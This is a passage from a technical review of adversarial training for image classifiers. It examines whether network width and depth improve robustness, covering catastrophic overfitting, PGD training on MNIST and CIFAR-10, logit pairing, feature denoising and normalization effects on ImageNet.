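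A robustness ratio measured with a one-step attack can hide the same failure. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with one-step attacks. Its final accuracy was 80.80% on clean images and 76.62% on FGSM images, a ratio of 0.95. The normal-width Inception v3 had about the same ratio against step l.l., but the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against 10-step PGD was 0.00%.

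A ratio that rises with width under one-step attacks is therefore weak evidence that width helps. This is true even of the ImageNet width test, because its step l.l. attack avoided the most obvious label leak but not gradient masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also make a network robust and then suddenly lose that robustness. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM ended with 0% accuracy against PGD. Stopping training early gave 71.14% accuracy on clean images and 38.86% against PGD, so the network had been robust earlier in training.

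The random starts that prevented the collapse in Wong and colleagues' runs worked only with a moderate step. A step of 10 gave 46.06% accuracy against PGD, but a step of 16, which forces nearly every pixel to the edge of the budget, gave 0.00% again. They thought the important part was starting from a non-zero perturbation, but later work found that a random start mostly delays the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start postponed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), random-start training at ε = 16 reached 22.24% against PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on PGD itself. The paper attributes the benefit of a random start to a shorter average perturbation, since a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances.

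To follow the collapse more closely, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Tramèr and colleagues had measured the same kind of misalignment on ImageNet.

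Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. On this account, training does not repair the damage because the damage barely changes the loss. His measurements also suggest that, at least in this network, no barrier in the loss separates the robust solution from the degenerate one that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

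Other studies of what the collapsed network relies on have proposed explanations similar to label leaking. Zhao and colleagues argued that the perturbations of a collapsed network contain a component that identifies the class and works like the hidden trigger in a backdoor attack. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that rewarded perturbations for differing from the running average for their class. The network then finished training with 33.99% accuracy against 10-step PGD instead of 0.00%. Their other evidence is less direct. After the collapse, the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class signal must be a small part of each perturbation.

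Two earlier papers support the same conclusion. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, induced the collapse by modifying the images with features that identify the class but that small perturbations can change. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that as the FGSM step grows, a collapsed network's probability for the right class first falls and then rises again, as if the network detected the perturbation once it was large enough. One would expect this curve from the gradient reversal that Na and colleagues had found.

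There is much less evidence on whether width makes the collapse more likely. In the 2023 experiments, WideResNet28-10, which has far more parameters than an 18-layer network, also collapsed. The most direct observation comes from *ZeroGrad* (2021), which introduced a method that prevents collapse by setting the smallest gradient values to zero before the attack step. A network with 34 layers and a width factor of 10 needed a larger share of zeros than an 18-layer one. The paper hypothesizes that networks with more filters are more vulnerable to a single large weight update, but this is only one comparison, and the two networks also differ in depth. The newer work on causes does not settle the question, because Pan used only 18-layer networks, as did Zhao and colleagues in their main experiments.

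Even if width has no effect on the risk of collapse, the collapse can make a comparison of model sizes unreliable. Pan lists published results for the random-start method on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, with a mean accuracy of 43.09% under AutoAttack. The standard deviation between runs was 5.33 points, compared with 0.08 for PGD training. With one run per width, a difference of several points could be due to chance.

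### Remedies

Kurakin and colleagues recommended against testing with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. They suggested using FGSM with the network's predicted label instead. This removes the leak at test time, but it can slightly overstate accuracy under attack, because if the network misclassifies the clean image, the attack pushes it away from the wrong answer and may push it towards the right one.

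Tramèr and colleagues advised testing with both transferred and direct attacks to expose gradient masking. Direct attacks also need enough steps. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy against a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the network was failing against 10-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed making some of the attack images for training on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. This lowered an Inception v3's highest error rate across a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the network remained vulnerable to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

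Training on multi-step attacks addresses the cause more directly but takes longer. Using the same accelerated schedule for both, Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes with 7-step PGD and 46.06% in 12 minutes with their best one-step method. Pan narrowed this gap by resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against 10-step PGD on held-out images fell by more than 8 points. With the reset and a modified one-step loss, he reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, almost the same as multi-step training with weight averaging, and none of his four runs collapsed. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training because the running average drifted too.

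Any comparison of model widths that relies on one-step adversarial training needs several runs at each width and a multi-step attack test both during training and at the end.

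## How much capacity did PGD training need on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on PGD adversarial examples with random starts. On MNIST, networks below a minimum size learned to predict the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10 they compared two sizes, and both learned. The larger network, with about a hundred times as many parameters, was 7.9 points more accurate on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate against 20-step PGD.

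### The smallest MNIST networks

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. A pooling step after each convolution halved the height and width of the image. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units and trained each size on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images at ε = 0.3.

Nearly all the weights lie between the second convolution and the hidden layer. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so two pooling steps leave a 7-by-7 grid for each of the 4 filters. Each hidden unit receives 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 numbers, and 64 units need 196 × 64 = 12,544 weights. A network w times as wide needs 12,544w² weights there, or about 3.2 million at width 16.

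Even the smallest networks became accurate classifiers with standard training, but with PGD training they predicted one fixed class. Mądry and colleagues published these results as curves, so the exact figures below come from *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the series with the same design and 40-step PGD.

| Width | Filters | Hidden units | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
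|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 98.25% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 98.72% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 99.07% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 99.20% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 99.31% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 show the digit 1, so a network that always predicts 1 has an accuracy of 11.35%. No attack can change its prediction, so its clean and robust accuracy are equal and its robustness ratio is 1.00, even though it is useless as a classifier.

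Training can settle on such an answer because of how the loss is calculated. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, whatever the attacker does. If a small network classifies clean digits well, but PGD can push its probability for the right digit down to 1%, its loss on those attacked images is ln 100, or about 4.6. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only, so the constant answer has the lower training loss. They concluded that a small network has to give up accuracy on clean images to get any robustness.

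PGD training needed width 4, with 16 times as many weights in the largest layer, to reach 98.15% clean accuracy, about what standard training had reached at width 1. Gains in robust accuracy were much smaller beyond width 4. The first doubling added 2.1 points and the second added 1.1. Ye and colleagues reported each network's results from the point in training where its loss on the test images was lowest, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

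### How firm is the minimum size?

*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) credits Mądry and colleagues with finding that networks with capacities 1, 2 and 3 collapse, which is consistent with a minimum width of 4. The minimum was different in other experiments. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that LeNet-5, another small convolutional network, collapsed to one class at 1, 4 and 8 times its initial size, though standard training worked at those sizes.

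In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained a narrowest MNIST network with 4 and 8 filters, the same numbers as in the width-2 network that failed for Ye and colleagues. It reached 97.0% accuracy on clean images and 87.1% against 40-step PGD. The two training recipes were almost the same, with the same optimiser and learning rate and about 83 passes through the data. A network of this size can therefore learn under PGD training, but details such as the initial weights may decide whether it does.

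The success of PGD training also depends on the network's design, not just its number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues trained a small LeNet and a ResNet-18 with a sixteenth of its usual filters. Calculated from their layer sizes, the LeNet has about 60,000 weights and the ResNet about 45,000. After PGD training, the LeNet scored 10.00% on both clean and attacked images, the same as random guessing among ten equally common classes. The smaller ResNet, which had batch normalization and shortcut connections that the LeNet lacked, reached 57.16% on clean images and 34.40% under attack.

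A larger perturbation budget can also cause training to fail. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the width-16 MNIST network against PGD at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3. No classifier could succeed above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image grey, but this doesn't explain a failure at 0.4. The experiment did not include wider networks, so it doesn't show whether more capacity would have helped.

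### Ten times the width on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network with three stages of five residual units, each with two 3-by-3 convolutions. The simple version had 16, 32 and 64 filters in the three stages, which gives about 0.46 million parameters. The wide version had 160, 320 and 640, which gives about 45.9 million.

They trained both against 7-step PGD at ε = 8, with random crops and flips of the training images. The table compares the results with those of standard training.

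| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues wrote that capacity alone helps, because the wider network resisted one-step attacks better even after standard training. Against 20-step PGD, however, the wider network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate and still misclassified more than 96% of the images.

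With PGD training, extra width mostly improved accuracy on clean images, which rose by 7.9 points, compared with 2.5 points with standard training. The loss in clean accuracy from using PGD training instead of standard training therefore fell from 13.3 points to 7.9. This matters because lower clean accuracy is one of the main reasons not to use adversarial training.

Widening the network removed a similar share of clean errors after standard training (34%) and PGD training (38%). The gain in percentage points was three times as large after PGD training because there were far more clean errors to remove. Errors under 20-step PGD fell by only 4%.

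The gain in robust accuracy also shrank as the attack got stronger, from 4.4 points against FGSM to 2.9 against 7-step PGD and 2.1 against 20-step PGD. With 10,000 test images, a difference of 2.1 points is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it, but each network had only one reported run.

The wide network did worse than the simple one on the robustness ratio, which Kurakin and colleagues had used on ImageNet a year earlier. Its ratio against 20-step PGD was 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the simple network. The attack changed the answer on about 48% of the images that the wide network classified correctly when clean, and about 45% for the simple network. In the ImageNet experiments, the ratio had instead risen with width.

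The wide network is still the better classifier because it classifies more images correctly, both with and without an attack. The ratio fell because the extra images it classified correctly were mostly easy to attack. The ratio is therefore a poor way to choose between two networks, as the perfect score of the collapsed MNIST networks also shows.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from these experiments that adversarial training generally needs a high-capacity model. The MNIST collapse supports this for the smallest networks. The CIFAR-10 results support it less well, since a network with under half a million parameters trained successfully and reached 95% of the wide network's robust accuracy.

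### Training loss

Mądry and colleagues also found that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on the PGD images used in training fell as capacity grew. They took this as evidence that larger networks can fit adversarial examples increasingly well.

A wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero, so the lowest achievable worst-case loss cannot rise with width. Training is not guaranteed to find the best weights, but in the experiment it did find better solutions in the wider network.

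However, a lower loss on training images may not carry over to new images, because a network with tens of millions of parameters can memorise how to resist attacks on 50,000 training images without learning to resist attacks on others. Ding and colleagues' width experiments show that this happened on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks transferred between networks

Mądry and colleagues tested whether greater capacity also protects against transferred attacks. They trained two copies of each CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights, generated adversarial images with PGD on one copy and tested them on the other. The simple PGD-trained network classified 57.7% of these images correctly, and the wide one 64.2%. They concluded that greater capacity makes attacks transfer less well.

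Most of this 6.5-point difference again comes from the wide network's higher clean accuracy. The transferred attack lowered accuracy by 21.7 points for the simple network and 23.1 for the wide one, so they kept nearly the same share of their clean accuracy, 73% and 74%.

The results for attacks between the two sizes show a less clear pattern. The table below includes only PGD-trained networks, and each attack used 7 steps.

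| Network under attack | Clean | Attack made on a simple network | Attack made on a wide network | Attack using its own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79.4% | 57.7% | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Wide | 87.3% | 72.1% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

Against adversarial images generated on a wide network, the simple network was 1 percentage point more accurate than the wide one, despite its much lower clean accuracy. Each network was weakest against attacks generated on its own design. An attacker who knows the wide network's design and can train a copy therefore removes much of its advantage.

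With standard training, PGD images transferred more easily between copies of the wide network than between copies of the simple one. The simple network classified 6.6% of the transferred images correctly and the wide one 0.0%. Extra width reduced transfer only when the networks were trained on PGD images.

Adversarial images made for one network transfer to another when the two have similar gradients, because a direction that raises one network's loss then tends to raise the other's. Mądry and colleagues therefore measured the angles between the gradients of independently trained networks and found that the correlation weakened as capacity increased. On MNIST, doubling the filters from 32 and 64 to 64 and 128 slightly increased accuracy on transferred images, even after standard training.

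### Where the gains level off

Ding and colleagues tested a wider range of network sizes on MNIST. Their reference network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, the same as the one Mądry and colleagues used for their main MNIST results. They scaled it by factors from 0.125 to 4 and trained every version against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3.

| Width factor | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
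|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 97.0% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

Robust accuracy on test images stopped rising at half the reference width, but on training images it kept rising until it was almost perfect. The network at width factor 4 has roughly 64 times as many weights as the one at 0.5, yet it was no more robust on test images. The smallest network was equally robust on training and test images, which suggests that it was too small to fit even the training set.

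Ding and colleagues then changed the images while keeping the digits recognisable. They rounded every pixel to black or white in one version and blurred the digits' edges in others. Blurring puts more pixels at intermediate greys, where a perturbation of 0.3 can have more effect. With the heaviest blurring, robust test accuracy rose from 71.7% at the smallest width to 86.9% at width factor 2, a gain of 15.2 points. The gain from the smallest width to the best was 8.1 points on ordinary MNIST and 3.6 on the black-and-white version.

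Blurring hardly affected standard training, and even the smallest network reached 98.4% on the most heavily blurred digits. The capacity that helps with robustness therefore depends on how the pixel values are distributed as well as on how hard the images are to classify. A minimum network size found on MNIST may therefore not apply to photographs.

For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used a 28-layer wide residual network at three widths and tested it with 10-step PGD at ε = 8.

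| Width factor | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.1% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The first increase in width helped a great deal. The second raised clean accuracy by 7.0 points and robust accuracy on training images by almost 40, but lowered robust accuracy on test images by 2.3. The widest network had largely memorised the attacked training images. The likely cause of the drop is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images as training continues.

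As in the comparison by Mądry and colleagues, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7 or 8 points, but robust accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of rising by about 2. Mądry and colleagues had expected still larger networks to improve their CIFAR-10 results. The widths tested by Ding and colleagues suggest that size alone would not be enough under the same training recipe. Ding and colleagues found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising with the number of training images, whereas on MNIST it levelled off at 27,000 images.

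Ye and colleagues got steadier gains from width. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five widths, doubling from a sixteenth of the usual width up to the full width. Robust accuracy rose from 34.40% to 42.45%, 44.99%, 47.28% and 49.31%. Each doubling after the first added 2.0 to 2.5 points. Clean accuracy rose from 57.16% at the narrowest width to 82.71% at the full width.

The stopping rule may explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues trained for a fixed 80,000 batches, about 205 passes through the data, so their figures include any damage from overfitting late in training. Ye and colleagues chose the point with the lowest loss on the test images, before much of that damage occurred. Choosing a stopping point on test images is bad practice for reporting an absolute score, but it better shows what each width could reach. On this evidence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving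 slowly with width when training stopped before overfitting did much damage.

The robustness ratio stayed close to 0.6 across the ResNet-18 series and was 0.60 for both the narrowest and the widest network. The 2016 measure would therefore have shown no effect of width, although accuracy under attack was 15 percentage points higher for the widest network than for the narrowest.

### The same networks under stronger attacks

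Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts. The network is very robust either way. The MNIST results in the two repeats above also came from 40-step PGD and may be too high by a similar amount, about 4 points, so differences of a point or less between widths mean little.

Croce and Hein later measured the MNIST model's accuracy at 88.50% under AutoAttack and 98.53% on clean images. The AutoAttack figure is only 0.8 points below the model's accuracy under the strongest attack in the original paper. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while both PGD versions in AutoAttack left it at 90.57%. An attack without gradients should not beat attacks that use them, so the network probably has some gradient masking.

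AutoAttack reduced the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, 1.8 points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20-step PGD. Gradient-based attacks were the strongest against this network, and the gradient-free Square Attack alone left accuracy at 53.10%.

Croce and Hein did not test the simple CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, so its 2.1-point deficit to the wide network is unconfirmed under that attack. AutoAttack lowered the wide network's accuracy by almost 2.1 points. If it lowered the simple network's accuracy by less, the benefit of ten times the width could be smaller than 2.1 points.

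There is evidence that weak attacks can exaggerate the benefit of width. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares CIFAR-10 networks of one simple design at widths 1 and 16, using a PGD attack that limits the perturbation's L2 norm instead of the change to each pixel. The wider network was 10.14 percentage points more accurate under the ordinary attack. The difference was 0.41 points when the attack also corrected for losses that round to zero, which was the main problem, and for points where the network has no well-defined gradient.

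That was the largest correction among the attacks compared. It does not transfer directly to the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which had a different design and perturbation limit.

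## Do deeper networks keep gaining robustness on ImageNet?

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ImageNet networks of 152 to 638 layers and found that robust accuracy was still rising at 638, with each doubling of depth adding about 2.2 points. In the same experiments, leaving clean images out of the training batches added 18.3 points for a network of fixed size. Multi-step adversarial training had first been applied to ImageNet only the year before, and the first apparent success did not hold up.

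### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues got only 3.9% accuracy at ε = 16 from PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images. They then added a term to the loss. Logits are the scores that a network gives the labels before it converts them to probabilities, and adversarial logit pairing penalises a network for giving different logits to a clean image and its attacked version:

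$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i^{adv})\big)$$

J is the usual loss on the mixed batch, f(x) is the list of logits for an image, D measures how far apart two lists are, m is the number of images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The usual loss trains the network to classify an attacked image of a cat as a cat, and the penalty also trains it to treat that image as more similar to the clean original than to other images of cats.

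Inception v3's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9% against the strongest of a set of attacks with at most 10 steps, and its clean accuracy was 72%. Kannan and colleagues also tried ResNet-101, which has 44.5 million parameters compared with Inception v3's 25 million. It was 2.3 percentage points more accurate against direct attacks but 10.7 points less accurate against transferred ones.

The gain disappeared under longer attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps against a residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the wrong label it aimed for 98.6% of the time. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than after standard training, with lower loss close to some images, so the attack needed more steps.

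Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so this test did not directly refute the 27.9%. But a later replication makes that figure hard to believe. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-101 with the original settings, and it scored 38.1% against 10 steps of PGD and 2.1% against 2,000 steps.

### Why a targeted attack is an easier test

The ImageNet experiments of 2018 and 2019 mostly used targeted attacks, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. Kannan and colleagues explained that ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by causing a minor error, such as mistaking one breed for another.

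Choosing the target class at random also makes a network look more robust. Suppose an attacker could make the network classify a photograph of a terrier as any of ten other breeds, but as nothing else. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds any of the ten. A random target is one of the ten only about 1% of the time, and an attack aimed at "teapot" will usually leave the classification as "terrier" unless it happens to produce another breed on the way. A network withstands the untargeted attack only if it withstands attacks towards all 999 wrong classes.

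Engstrom and colleagues therefore called robustness to targeted attacks the weaker claim. They also objected to training on targeted attacks, as Kannan and colleagues had done, because the inner maximisation should find the highest loss regardless of the resulting label. Accuracies from targeted tests should not be compared with accuracies from untargeted ones such as AutoAttack, even at the same ε.

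### Feature denoising

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports much better results from training only on attacked images, using 30 steps of targeted PGD. At ε = 16, a plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7% accuracy against 10-step PGD, and a ResNet-152 reached 52.5%. The ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy against 2,000 steps, with little decline between 1,000 and 2,000. Its clean accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after standard training.

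The researchers observed that a perturbation too small to see produces strong activity inside the network in irrelevant parts of the image. To suppress this activity, they added blocks that compute, for each position, a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving similar positions more weight. A small convolution processes the average, and the block adds the result to its original input. Four such blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy to 42.6% against a 2,000-step attack and to 65.3% on clean images.

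The extra blocks also add parameters, so the researchers trained a control network without the averaging in its blocks. They tested it on images made by five attacks from a 2017 competition, at ε = 32, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, the control 44.1%, and a denoising network with the same number of parameters as the control 46.2%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the averaging and the rest from the extra layers.

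After standard training, clean accuracy with the blocks stayed within 0.2 points of the plain network's. A design that looks no better on ordinary images can therefore still be more robust.

### Clean images in the batch

Xie and Yuille kept most of this setup, with a ResNet-152, 30-step targeted PGD at ε = 16 and 110 training epochs. They varied how many clean images they mixed with the attacked images in each batch, then tested with PGD of up to 2,000 steps.

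| Clean images kept | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

The network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images is 18.3 points less accurate under a 2,000-step attack than the network trained on attacked images only. It is, however, 3.7 points more accurate under a 10-step attack and 15.7 points more accurate on clean images. Removing 40% of the clean images from training lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 15.3%, and accuracy improved only when more were removed.

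Adding logit pairing to the mixed batch raised accuracy against 2,000 steps only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalization. They proposed that clean and attacked images come from different domains, meaning that their activations have different statistics. A batch normalization layer that processes both kinds computes a single mean and variance for the mixture, which describe neither kind well.

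To test this two-domain hypothesis, they gave the network separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images and shared all the other weights. The stored statistics of the two sets differed clearly, with larger means and variances for attacked images. One set must be chosen at test time. With the attacked set, the network scored 38.3% against a 2,000-step attack and 64.4% on clean images. With the clean set, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly more than after standard training. Since nobody knows in advance whether an image has been attacked, the network can't deliver both the 38.3% and the 79.3% in practice.

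Group normalization avoids that choice. It computes the mean and variance within groups of channels of a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. A network with group normalization, trained on the full mixture, reached 39.0% accuracy against 2,000-step attacks and 67.5% on clean images. Training on attacked images only gave about the same robustness, but its clean accuracy was 5.2 points lower.

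These two repairs are good evidence that the shared statistics caused the weakness. The two-domain hypothesis doesn't explain as well why the weakness appeared only under long attacks. Poorly fitting statistics should reduce accuracy at any number of attack steps, but the mixed network did better than the others at 10 steps. Accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets longer looks more like a sign of gradient masking.

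The problem also depends on the perturbation budget. Xie and Yuille found that at ε = 8, a network trained with ordinary batch normalization on batches of clean and adversarial images could still resist strong attacks. They suggested that smaller perturbations leave the clean and adversarial domains closer together.

### From 152 layers to 638

Xie and Yuille also found that, by the end of adversarial training, the batch statistics in the normalization layers had still not converged to the stored averages that the layers use at test time. Before varying depth, they trained with the stored averages for the last 10 passes through the data, which raised the ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. For the whole depth series, they used this method and trained only on attacked images.

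| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

Slightly more than quadrupling the depth, from 152 to 638 layers, raised accuracy by 4.5 points against 2,000-step attacks and by 5.1 points on clean images. The paper's text reports 68.7% clean accuracy for the deepest network, a gain of 6.1 points, but its table lists 67.2%. The robustness ratio hardly changed, from 0.68 to 0.69, so clean and robust accuracy rose by about the same proportion.

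Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. Their main evidence was that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under standard training. The difference is smaller in relative terms, because the adversarially trained network had many more errors left to remove. Its errors under attack fell by about 4%, while the standard network's errors fell by about 2%.

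The rise was also uneven. Going from 200 to 338 layers added 0.8 points, while going from 338 to 518 added 1.6, even though the first step was a larger proportional increase in depth. Each depth has a single reported run, and other settings moved the result by similar amounts. Halving the batch size from 4,096 images to 2,048 raised the ResNet-152 to 43.3%, most of the way to the ResNet-200's result. The differences between neighbouring depths are therefore not convincing, though the upward trend over the whole series is.

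Deeper networks did not lose robust accuracy on ImageNet test images, unlike the widest network that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, which makes attacked images harder to memorise.

The extra layers add a lot of training time. In the feature denoising experiments, adversarially training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. If training time grows in proportion to depth, a ResNet-638 would take about nine days on the same machines.

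### Was size the obstacle in 2016?

The experiments on ResNet-152 share one test, targeted PGD with 2,000 steps at ε = 16, so their gains are comparable.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove clean images from the batches | 20.9% | 39.2% | 18.3 |
| Increase depth from 152 to 638 layers | 42.2% | 46.7% | 4.5 |
| Add four denoising blocks | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |
| Use stored averages late in training | 39.2% | 42.2% | 3.0 |
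| Halve the batch size | 42.2% | 43.3% | 1.1 |

Quadrupling the depth improved robustness by about a quarter as much as removing clean images from training did. The 18.3-point gain from removing them is better understood as repairing a fault than as improving a sound method, because group normalization recovers nearly all of it with the clean images kept in. A researcher who had not found the fault could easily have mistaken it for a lack of capacity.

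In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step adversarial training failed, and they guessed that it might require much larger models. The clean images in their training batches may have contributed to the failure. Xie and Yuille trained the same ResNet-152 with different numbers of attack steps, with and without clean images, and tested each version against a 2,000-step attack.

| Attack steps in training | Attacked and clean images | Attacked images only |
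|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.2% |

With 5 attack steps, one of two networks of the same size learned nothing useful against a strong attack, and the other reached 35.9%. The mixed recipe and logit pairing both depended heavily on the number of attack steps. Xie and Yuille's logit-pairing networks trained with 10 steps all scored between 0.7% and 3.3%, whether they had 101 or 152 layers, and the one trained with 30 steps scored 23.0%.

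Networks did not need to be much larger than the ones available in 2016. The ResNet-101 that reached 49.7% against 10-step PGD has less than half the parameters of the widest Inception network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. This is strong evidence against the guess that Inception v3 was too small, though not proof, because the designs differ.

It is less certain what did go wrong in 2016. Mixed batches are the obvious explanation, but two details don't fit it well. Kurakin and colleagues drew most of their training budgets from below 8, where Xie and Yuille found that mixing did no lasting harm. Kurakin and colleagues also reported a significant loss of clean accuracy, whereas the ResNet-152 networks trained on mixed batches kept about 78%. The 2016 attack started from the clean image every time, which may have mattered too.

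The 3.9% accuracy that Kannan and colleagues reported for Inception v3 in 2018 has the same difficulty. Training on mixed batches cannot explain that result alone, because the ResNet-152 trained on mixed batches with 10 attack steps scored 56.6% against a 10-step attack and collapsed only against longer ones, whereas Inception v3 collapsed under attacks of 10 steps or fewer.

### Smooth activation functions

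Changing the activation function can also improve robustness more than adding depth. ReLU, the usual choice, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero. Adversarial training uses slopes to build the attack and to update the weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that the jump makes both the attack and the updates worse.

They tested this on a ResNet-50 at ε = 4, training with one-step attacks from random starts and testing with 200-step PGD. They first kept ReLU in the network but computed some gradients as if it were a smooth function. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 34.5% when only the attack used the smooth gradients, to 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9% when both did. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, raised robust accuracy to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8%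 to 69.7%.

Gradient masking might explain part of the gain, as it might for the activation functions that Kurakin and colleagues tried in 2016, but there is evidence against it here. Accuracy fell from 48.7% with 5 attack steps to 42.7% with 50 and then only to 42.3% with 200, so the attack had nearly converged. Xie and colleagues found mixed results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, where three smooth functions improved on ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points but SiLU did significantly worse.

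They then enlarged the ResNet-50 in several ways, with each activation function.

| Network | Clean, SiLU | Robust, ReLU | Robust, SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
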